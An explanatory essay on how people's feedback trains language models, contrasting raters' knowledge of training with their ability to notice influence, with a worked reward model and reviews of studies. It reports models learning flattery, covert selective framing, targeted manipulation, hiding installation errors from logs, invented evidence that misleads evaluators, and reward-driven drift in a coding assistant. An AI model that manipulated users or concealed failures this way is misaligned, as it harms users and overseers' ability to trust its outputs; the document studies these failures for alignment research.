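# Knowing that one's feedback trains an AI, and being able to notice the influence one rewards

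## The two conditions and how feedback trains a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model learns to do this from an enormous body of existing writing. Its developers then train it further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Part of this second stage relies on people's reactions to the model's answers, such as a click on a thumbs-up, a choice between two replies, or sometimes just the fact that someone kept chatting. A *rater* is anyone whose reactions are used in this training, whether a company pays them to judge answers or they simply use the product.

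Developers use raters because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. But a reply can also win a good reaction by manipulating the rater, for example through flattery or by feeding a grievance. Raters could discourage this by reacting badly to it, but they may not know that their reactions train a model, or they may not notice that a reply has influenced them. The word "unaware" describes both problems, so they are easy to confuse. Whether fixing one also fixes the other depends on how reactions are used to train the model.

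### From a reaction to a changed model

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how feedback trains a model. Developers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They rate each response with a set of reward signals, then adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the rating is called the *reward*. OpenAI's signals reflect whether users like the responses, but also whether the responses are correct, helpful and safe.

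Training on feedback can make a model flatter people even if nobody wants it to. This happens through *selection*, in which training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. A model's output is partly random, so its reply to the same question varies slightly each time. Suppose one reply in twenty opens with a compliment, and those replies get a little more reward than the rest. The next version of the model will compliment people a little more often, and the version after that more often still.

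Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature that shows the feedback loop in a simple form. It suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above one in four, so training pushes the model not to make suggestions that fall below that. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher.

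Feedback in chat is sparser. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot for Meta on the heart emoji, which users attached to roughly one message in a thousand. They therefore used a million logged replies to train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart. Its predictions served as reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained without them. Because the reward model learns from users' clicks, each click also affects how it scores replies to other people.

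### Who reacts, and how

*Explicit feedback* is a deliberate judgment of an output, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgment. Han and colleagues mention several candidates: whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, whether the user comes back the next day. (They also call the heart "implicit", although a user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the emoji. Usage in the field is loose, and by the definition just given a heart is explicit.)

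Implicit feedback is common in ordinary conversation. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 logged chats and marked by hand every message in which a user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, asked for something missing or praised the answer. In the later turns of longer conversations, more than half of users' messages contained such feedback. Most of it was negative and very little was praise. A person who asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot wants the label and probably isn't thinking about grading the previous answer. Even mouse movements and gaze can serve as feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded both from 59 online workers as they read replies. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting which reply people preferred from 55% to 64%.

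Even doing nothing can count as feedback. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a worked example of training a code-completion model, the software logs a rejection if the user has not accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. Such inferences are often wrong. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives copying as an example. Users looking up facts copy answers that satisfy them, but users in open-ended chat rarely copy anything, even when satisfied, so not copying is weak evidence of dissatisfaction there.

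The other distinction is between paid annotators and users. Annotators follow written guidelines, and judging is their job. Users cost nothing and there are many more of them, which is part of their appeal to developers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so only tactics that work on annotators in general can earn it reward. A user's messages, however, reveal a good deal about the user, so training can favour replies fitted to that person's weak spots. The same can happen with annotators who chat with the model themselves, because their messages also reveal things about them.

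### Knowing and noticing

*Rater knowledge* means that the person knows their reaction will train a model. It comes in degrees. Someone may know, perhaps from a privacy notice, that a company collects conversations. They may also realise that a particular click, or a particular silence, will count as a reward. Knowing what that reaction will teach is harder still. For example, users of Meta's chatbot tended to leave a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the version trained most heavily on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed only gibberish. A user could have known that hearts train the chatbot without knowing that their own heart was teaching it to say goodbye.

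*Perception of influence* means that the person can notice, when reacting, that the output is changing their beliefs, feelings or choices. This has degrees too. The easiest thing to notice is a feature of the reply, such as flattery. Noticing an effect on oneself, such as feeling surer of being in the right than five minutes ago, is harder. A person can spot a compliment and wrongly believe it didn't affect them. The hardest task is judging how much of the new confidence came from the flattery and how much from any good reasons that came with it.

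Psychologists made similar distinctions long before chatbots. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, separates awareness of what triggers an automatic mental process, awareness of the process itself, and awareness of its outcome. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate what people need to correct a biased judgment. People must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to do so. Their example is a classic experiment in which people saw a number come up on a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. Their estimates shifted towards the number on the wheel. Someone who knew that the wheel had influenced them would still not know how far to adjust.

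Wanting to correct the bias matters as much as noticing it. The *penalty* is how much less favorable a rater's feedback becomes once they notice the influence. It can be zero, since many people recognize flattery and enjoy it anyway.

Because the conditions differ, their remedies do too. *Training disclosure* tells people that their reactions train a model, and acts first on rater knowledge. An *influence warning* tells people how a system may sway them, and is meant to improve perception.

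### A quarrel and four raters

Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether to apologise. She was mostly in the wrong, and a frank friend would tell her to apologise. The chatbot replies that her anger was natural and that she owes nobody an apology.

This reply is an instance of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Many researchers use a narrower definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, that a sycophantic model favours answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a false claim from direct praise of the user. Good advice belongs in the definition because a quarrel between sisters has no correct answer to check a reply against. OpenAI also used a broad definition after withdrawing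 an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and counted fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the faults. Sympathy by itself is harmless, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) locates the failure at the boundary between accommodating the user and keeping the answer's "epistemic integrity", roughly its honesty about what is true.

None of these definitions mentions whether the user notices. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complain in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate human perception. A test can show that the chatbot gave the user bad advice without showing whether she recognized that it was bad, and her feedback depends on whether she did.

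If the user neither knows that her feedback trains the model nor notices the flattery, she feels understood and writes back at length. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of success will reward the model's flattering reply.

Now suppose she knows nothing about training but does notice that the chatbot is flattering her when she came for advice. She closes the app in irritation and stays away the next day. She doesn't mean to rate the chatbot, but the company's logs now show a short conversation and no return visit, which is a negative signal. The signal is imprecise because people also leave when they have what they needed, and a company that counts only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would record nothing. But if the company does use the signal, it counts against the flattery, even though she didn't know she was giving feedback.

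In the opposite case, a user knows that her feedback trains the model but doesn't notice the influence she is rewarding. She has read about how chatbots learn, takes the responsibility seriously and, after some thought, gives a thumbs-up to a reply that seems wise to her. A paid annotator can make the same mistake, even with guidelines at hand. The annotator reads a user's account of a quarrel, the only account available, compares two replies and picks the warmer one because it seems fair. The annotator knows that this choice will train a model but doesn't notice that it rewards a sycophantic reply.

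If she knows that her feedback trains the chatbot and notices its influence on her, she can deliberately give the reply a thumbs-down, which is much easier for a developer to interpret than her closing the app. But if she doesn't mind the influence, perhaps because she enjoys hearing that she was right, she may knowingly reward it.

In this example, perception and the penalty together determine whether the feedback favors the sycophantic reply, while knowledge mostly affects how deliberate the feedback is and how easy it is to interpret. The example is invented, and real raters may behave differently. Knowledge could also affect the outcome indirectly, because a person who knows that her click trains the model might read more carefully and so notice more, or might penalize more heavily the influence she does notice. Only experiments on people can show how often either happens.

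### Influence, concealment and intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats incentive, intent, covertness and harm as separate matters. This distinguishes three questions that discussions of manipulative AI tend to confuse: why training favours influence at all, why it might favour influence that goes unnoticed, and whether the model means to influence anyone.

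Under their informal definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Here the reward depends on a person's reaction, which is affected by their mood and beliefs, so changing either is one way to get more reward. This can hold even when the rater is informed and attentive. Williams and colleagues say feedback is imperfect partly because people like having their biases confirmed and react before the consequences of advice arrive. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused, and those users were aware of what the model was giving them.

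The penalty is also needed to explain why training would favour *covert influence*, which the affected person usually does not notice, over *overt influence*, which they usually do. Raters who dislike being influenced will mark down the attempts they catch, so overt influence loses some of the reward it gained, while covert influence keeps it. If raters do not mind the attempts they catch, this pressure towards concealment disappears, but the pressure towards influence remains.

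Carroll and colleagues' notion of covertness can blur the two conditions. They define it as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is attempting to change them, and list the training process among the things people may be ignorant of. They suggest that people's poor understanding of how a system operates might serve as a proxy for covertness. The annotator in the quarrel example gives reason to doubt this proxy, since a person can understand the training process thoroughly and still fail to notice flattery.

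Selection does not require intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That definition fits a chatbot with secret instructions to sell something, but in the quarrel example there may be no hidden objective. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a case from Cursor's coding assistant, which the company retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. It drifted into asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until Cursor's staff noticed it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe the model as "recognizing" that it would not be punished, but selection is enough to explain the drift, because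 the model lost less reward by asking a question than by making a bad edit.

A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of its intent, because it may not reflect the process that produces the reply. Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users and then had them write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate the user, nearly always on the grounds that it was for the user's own good. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from it about the models' intent. The reward would have been the same whatever the models intended, since it depended only on the reply and the simulated user's reaction.

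## What theory predicts when raters know but cannot see

Training adds up many people's reactions, so small differences in how often they notice influence and how much they mind it can decide what a model learns. In the quarrel example, knowing about training made the user's feedback more deliberate but didn't change which reply it favoured. Simple arithmetic suggests that this knowledge can also backfire by shifting selection from overt to covert influence if it makes people harsher about the influence they notice but no better at noticing it.

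### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the chatbot can answer the user in one of three ways. A plain reply gives her advice and nothing else. An overt reply opens with lavish praise, which most people would recognise as flattery. A covert reply mentions only the facts that favour her side of the quarrel, and few people notice what is missing. The reward for each reply is:

reward = gain in approval − (chance that the rater notices × penalty)

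The plain reply earns zero reward. The other numbers are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Overt influence gains 0.3, and raters notice it 80% of the time. Covert influence gains only 0.2, on the guess that subtler tactics are weaker, and raters notice it 5% of the time. Uninformed raters, who don't know that their reactions train a model, subtract 0.1 when they notice influence. Informed raters subtract 0.5, perhaps because they feel responsible for what the model becomes.

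With uninformed raters, overt influence earns 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 and covert influence earns 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.195, so overt influence is slightly ahead. With informed raters, overt influence drops to 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.10, which is worse than the plain reply. Covert influence drops only to 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175, because informed raters penalize influence five times as heavily when they notice it but notice covert influence only 5% of the time.

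To see what these rewards do to a model, one has to turn them into frequencies. Developers commonly subtract a charge from the reward for moving away from the model they started with, which helps to keep its language fluent and varied. The charge is a number β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the set of probabilities that makes reward minus charge as large as possible:

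new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential comes from balancing reward against the penalty for changing the probabilities. The penalty depends on the logarithm of how many times each reply's probability has multiplied since the start. Moving a small amount of probability from reply A to reply B raises the expected reward, per unit moved, by B's reward minus A's. It raises the penalty, per unit moved, by β times B's logarithm minus A's. At the optimum these two changes are equal, so the difference between the logarithms equals the difference in reward divided by β.

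Physicists knew the formula as the Boltzmann distribution long before chatbots existed, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness.

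If β is 0.05, every extra 0.05 of reward multiplies a reply's probability by about 2.7. Suppose overt and covert influence start out equally common. When raters are uninformed, overt influence ends up ahead by exp(0.025/0.05), or 1.65 to 1. When raters are informed, and more severe as a result, covert influence ends up ahead by exp(0.275/0.05), or about 245 to 1, with everything else unchanged.

Perception can also vary. If raters notice covert influence every time and still notice overt influence 80% of the time, covert influence earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.10 from uninformed raters and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30 from informed ones. The table shows all four combinations for a model that starts with 90% plain replies, 5% overt influence and 5% covert influence.

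| What raters have | Reward, overt | Reward, covert | Plain replies after training | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.22 | 0.195 | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| Knowledge only | −0.10 | 0.175 | 35% | 0.3% | 65% |
| Perception only | 0.22 | 0.10 | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Both | −0.10 | −0.30 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

In this example, knowledge alone nearly eliminates flattery and reduces the total share of replies that influence the rater from 88% to 65%. But the share that do so covertly roughly doubles, and a developer who checked the model by looking for flattery would conclude that the problem had gone away. Perception alone removes most of the covert influence but leaves a model that flatters people openly, because raters who don't know their feedback trains the model barely mind flattery.

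### Why noticing does more than minding

Covert influence stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds the gain divided by the chance of being noticed. For a gain of 0.2, the penalty must exceed 0.2 if raters always notice, and 4 (0.2 ÷ 0.05) if they notice 5% of the time.

So perception alone is enough if people mind the influence even slightly more than they enjoyed it, though the uninformed raters above, with a penalty of 0.1, don't mind it that much. Knowledge alone is enough only if it makes people mind the influence twenty times as much as they enjoyed it, which is eight times the penalty that the informed raters impose.

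In a range between those extremes, harsher penalties encourage concealment. Overt and covert influence earn the same reward at a penalty of about 0.13, and covert influence earns more above that. Above 0.375, overt influence earns less than a plain reply, but covert influence still earns more than one until the penalty reaches 4.

A penalty of 4 may not be possible. When developers ask raters to choose between two replies, as many do, the most a rater can do about a manipulative reply is vote for the other one. Suppose a covert reply beats a plain one 60% of the time among people who don't notice anything wrong, and the 5% who do notice always vote against it. The covert reply still wins 57% of all votes. How strongly the 5% object doesn't change the result, because each of them has one vote.

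In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how such votes affect a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from the votes, and training then applies the exponential formula to what it has learned. They compare replies that agree with a user's false belief with replies that correct it. When training changes the model only slightly, agreement becomes more common if its average learned reward is higher than that of correction. If a standard model of choice fits the raters' votes, this happens exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer agreement, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting reply, are above zero. Because the average is over log-odds, near-unanimous rejection of a few agreeing replies can outweigh a mild preference for the rest, but only if nearly all raters see the fault in those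 few.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop training from making it more common than it was at the start. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another, the smallest sufficient penalty is the difference between the two. In the invented example that difference is 0.2, the same threshold as for a rater who always notices. The remedy likewise depends on a program that detects agreement every time. They warn that any real detector will make mistakes, since a reply can endorse a view through selective framing, and that training against the detector may exploit those mistakes.

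Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the gap predicts behaviour. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This supports the link between reward and behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the people whose votes trained those reward models noticed the sycophancy in the replies they compared.

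### When raters don't mind

The reward for covert influence minus the reward for overt influence equals the difference in their gains plus the penalty times how much more often raters notice overt influence. If the penalty is zero, the second term disappears, and so does any pressure towards concealment as such. In the example, overt influence then gets a reward of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for covert influence, and ends up ahead by about 7 to 1.

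Even without a penalty, training could favour covert influence if it gained more approval. For instance, flattery may please people more when they take it for an honest opinion, so going unnoticed would be part of how it gains approval. A developer who wanted to know why a model had become subtle would have to distinguish this explanation from one based on a penalty, and the final model's behaviour might look the same under both.

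The arithmetic also does not depend on whether raters know that they are selecting anything. Uninformed raters select too, since they impose a penalty of their own. Cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, offer a rough check. Some host species throw out odd-looking eggs, presumably without knowing that this shapes the next generation of cuckoos, while others accept them. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports that the rate at which a host species rejects such eggs predicts how closely the cuckoos that use it match its eggs. That fits the model, in which there is no pressure to conceal where there is no penalty. But this is a correlation across species, and *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* reports evidence that cuckoos also contribute to the match by picking nests whose eggs resemble their own. Hosts also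 evolve in response, whereas raters have no comparable process that would make them better at noticing with every round of training. For African cuckoos and the drongos they exploit, *When perfection isn't enough* predicts that drongos reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs despite near-perfect mimicry, because each female drongo's eggs have their own pattern.

### What the result depends on

The claim that knowledge moves selection towards covert influence rests mainly on the assumption that knowing about training changes the penalty but not the chance of noticing. But knowledge might also sharpen attention. With a penalty of 0.5, covert influence is rewarded on average only if raters notice it less than 40% of the time. If knowledge doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, covert influence would still earn 0.15. If it raised the rate to 50%, covert influence would earn −0.05 and training disclosure would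 work by itself. The prediction therefore depends on how much knowledge sharpens attention, which can't be worked out from the arithmetic. The assumed jump in the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 also needs evidence, because disclosure changes nothing in this model if knowing about training doesn't make people harsher.

The example also treats the gain as fixed. Informed raters might be warier from the start and give less credit to a reply for pleasing them, which would reduce the reward for both kinds of influence.

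The formula multiplies each tactic's starting probability, so a tactic that the model never uses can't become more common, however much reward it would earn. If covert influence starts out a thousand times rarer than overt influence, its 245-fold advantage with informed raters still leaves it about four times rarer. Repeated rounds of training could close the gap if developers measured the penalty for change from the latest version of the model each time. A larger β makes that penalty heavier. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 shrinks the advantage of covert influence with informed raters from 245-fold to 1.7-fold, but doesn't reverse it.

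The example also treats all covert influence as the same, although real tactics differ. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training, a few rare replies with extremely high rewards can decide whether a behaviour becomes more common, even if the behaviour receives less reward on average. Training could therefore spread the few attempts at manipulation that nobody notices, even if most attempts are clumsy and poorly rewarded. Improving raters' perception might not prevent this, because once they learn to recognise one tactic, training could favour another that they still miss. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* describes a biological model with a similar result, in which hosts that learn to recognise their own eggs select for parasites whose eggs match theirs more closely.

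A real population of raters will include both informed and uninformed people. If the model can't tell them apart and the reward reflects the average rater, the average penalty passes the tipping point of 0.13 once about one rater in twelve is informed. If users' messages reveal who is informed, the formula applies to each conversation separately, and training can favour flattery for one user and selective facts for another. This is a case of the targeting that Williams and colleagues describe.

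Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply. A writer who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it, whereas an independent annotator may not share the belief. The user in the quarrel can't tell that the chatbot has endorsed an error if she believes the error herself.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

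The invented numbers are based on the assumption that a rater penalises only what she notices, but people can also suspect things they haven't seen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a more developed theory that includes such suspicion. In it, an AI agent carries out a task, and a rater sees only some of what it does and uses that to judge what happened. She then compares two runs of the task and tends to choose the one she believes went better. The bigger the difference seems to her, the more reliably she chooses that run.

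These raters always know their role, which is to compare runs, and they judge by what they really want. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions about human choice optimistic, because real people are less consistent. Any failure the theory predicts therefore comes from the raters' limited view, and better motivation wouldn't prevent it.

Training on such comparisons maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater rather than how good it is. Lang and colleagues define two resulting failures, each by comparison with the truly best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more on average than they do the best policy, and it also looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less on average than they do the best policy, and it is in fact worse. They illustrate overjustification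 with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour on planning. Instead, the student spends the whole hour proving how much work there was, which leaves the adviser better informed but is a worse use of the time.

The paper's main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If training settles on a policy that isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, how good it looks minus how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. The trained policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. The rater must therefore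 overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

Neither definition mentions intent, and Lang and colleagues conclude that misleadingness is not "on its own" part of what training optimises, which agrees with the point about a penalty of zero. In one of their examples, two cases differ only in the value of a single outcome. Training picks the same action in both for the same reason, although the action is worse than it looks in one case and better than it looks in the other.

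Their main example is an agent that installs software through a computer's command line. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, worth 1 point to the user, and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only the log. The agent can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add an instruction that discards error messages. If it hides a failure, the user loses a further r points, which represent how much she dislikes having the error hidden from her.

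If a log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let *p* be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. A visible failure lowers her rating of the agent by 5 points. A hidden one lowers it by *p* × (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding, because she only suspects it. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hides errors, so hiding them raises the agent's expected rating whenever *p* is less than 5/(5 + r). If she dislikes a hidden failure twice as much as a visible one (r = 5), training selects the agent that hides errors unless she thinks a log without CUDA is at least as likely as not to conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues also simulated this example, and the agent's behaviour switched at the predicted threshold. They see the same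 kind of deception in training experiments by Wen and colleagues, whose raters had limited time.

A suspicious rater can therefore penalise influence that nobody has seen, which the small model left out. If an installation has a better than one in three chance of succeeding, the agent should attempt it, and training with a sufficiently suspicious rater produces an agent that does so and reports its errors honestly. If the chance is lower, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But an honest stop leaves the same log as a hidden failure, so the suspicious rater marks it down. Training then selects an agent that attempts the installation anyway, with full logging, because she rates even a visible failure above a log with no record of the installation. Something similar could happen with advice, where a rater who distrusts every warm reply will also penalise sympathy that the user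 deserves, and the model may learn to sound cold.

The rater of a software agent may not know what the agent did, whereas the user who asks about her sister can read the whole reply but may not know how it affected her. One could extend the theory to her case by counting her changed state of mind as part of what happened, and as something she sees poorly. But Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's values are fixed and that her moods don't carry over, and they leave out systems that act directly on what the rater observes. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover influence that changes what a person wants.

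### Whether developers can correct for what raters miss

A developer who knew what raters believe when they see a silent log could correct for those beliefs when interpreting their votes. Lang and colleagues find that even with unlimited votes and a perfect account of the raters' beliefs, the developer can recover what raters value only up to an *ambiguity*, a set of changes to their values that would leave every vote the same. Sometimes the ambiguity is zero and the correction works.

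In the CUDA example it is not zero. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent added the instruction to hide errors, so the raters' votes determine only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values. A reward model could assign a very high value to succeeding with errors hidden, offset it with a low value for succeeding openly, and still predict every vote correctly. An agent trained on that reward would hide errors even if the developer had described the raters' beliefs correctly.

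A second example uses NumPy, a library for numerical work, which installs silently when nothing goes wrong. Uncorrected training produces an agent that skips the installation and still gets credit if the rater is trusting, or one that fills the log with detail she would rather not read if she is sceptical. Here the votes do contain enough information, and accounting for the rater's limited view fixes both problems. Across four simulated settings, two for each example, ordinary training never found the best policy and the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because under their theory the votes were not enough to determine the best policy.

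They also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about what raters believe cause only small mistakes about what they value. Learning the beliefs is harder, since they differ from person to person and nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs in terms of the features that people care about. In an early experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball could credit their approval to grasping, which is what the raters wanted to reward. The ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs, across everything they see, are varied enough to span every combination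 of features that can occur. Nobody can list those features exactly, so Lang and Forré require only a model of belief flexible enough to include the true one, and they offer a preliminary proposal for building it from existing AI models.

For influence, a developer would need to know how a reply had changed the rater's opinion without her noticing, and how she would have judged the reply without that change. The developer can't learn this from her feedback, because she would give the same feedback if the reply had simply been good.

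Lang and colleagues describe one case in which knowledge fully makes up for a limited view. If the rater knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its consequences, her judgments are right on average even if she sees nothing of what happened, because she knows how often the agent hides failures and takes that into account. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and knowing an agent's policy is different from rater knowledge. A user can know that her thumbs-up trains a chatbot and have no idea how often it flatters people. An influence warning gives her a rough idea of the chatbot's behavior, but she would still have to work out how much the warning applies to the reply she is reading.

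## Experiments that train models on fallible feedback

The arithmetic in the last section used invented numbers for how often raters notice influence. Several research groups have tested the idea behind it by training models on feedback that misses certain faults and examining what the models do. These experiments change what the feedback can detect but not what raters know about training, so they test the part of the argument about noticing influence and bear only indirectly on the part about knowing that feedback trains the model.

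### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two models with 7 billion parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even for 2024. One model answered questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading test whose texts run to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. QuALITY's correct answers come from several people who read without a time limit, and each APPS problem has a set of tests, about 34 on average, that a correct program must pass. The researchers could therefore check whether the answers and programs people accepted were correct.

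After training both models by reinforcement learning, they asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers, recruited through a freelancing site, judged the QuALITY answers and had three minutes for each, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write their own tests and run the code.

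Training barely improved the correctness of the outputs, but the evaluators accepted more of them, including many more of the wrong ones.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | People's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY | People's preferences between chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
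| APPS | Two simple tests of the program | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues give the rise in the share of wrong outputs accepted as 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS. These figures are in percentage points, since the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% for APPS. Both are relative increases of about 60%.

The evaluators had a financial incentive to be careful. They earned $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned between $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict and $9 for a fully confident correct one. They used the whole three minutes on passages from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier version's (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model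 was trained, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest that training made the model's errors harder to spot. Before training, wrong arguments often had obvious flaws, such as defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong choice with invented figures on economic benefits. The evaluator could have checked the passage but agreed with the model, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3%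 for the earlier model's program.

This resembles the predicted shift from overt to covert influence, but with errors instead of flattery. Only the faults that people readily catch became rarer.

### Who supplied the reward

The 45 evaluators judged the models' outputs only after training, so their judgments did not affect the reward. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments in an earlier study, with instructions to do their best and no time limit. The other was trained on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For APPS, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.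 This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

The evaluators knew that they were judging a model's output, which is a weaker kind of knowledge than rater knowledge, and knowing this didn't stop them from being misled. The experiment shows that people can miss errors that training has made harder to see, even when they judge deliberately and earn more for judging well. This gives some reason to doubt that knowledge would help by making raters try harder, but it doesn't rule that out, since Wen and colleagues had no group of less motivated evaluators for comparison.

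In a check on the cause, models trained on actual correctness instead of the imperfect rewards became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the persuasive errors came from the limits of what the reward could detect, not from reinforcement learning by itself.

### What the model could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the QuALITY experiment's code while trying to build on it. During training, the model received only roughly the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o, another language model they used to check the shortened stories, judged that about 86 to 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. The model being trained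 therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether its answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

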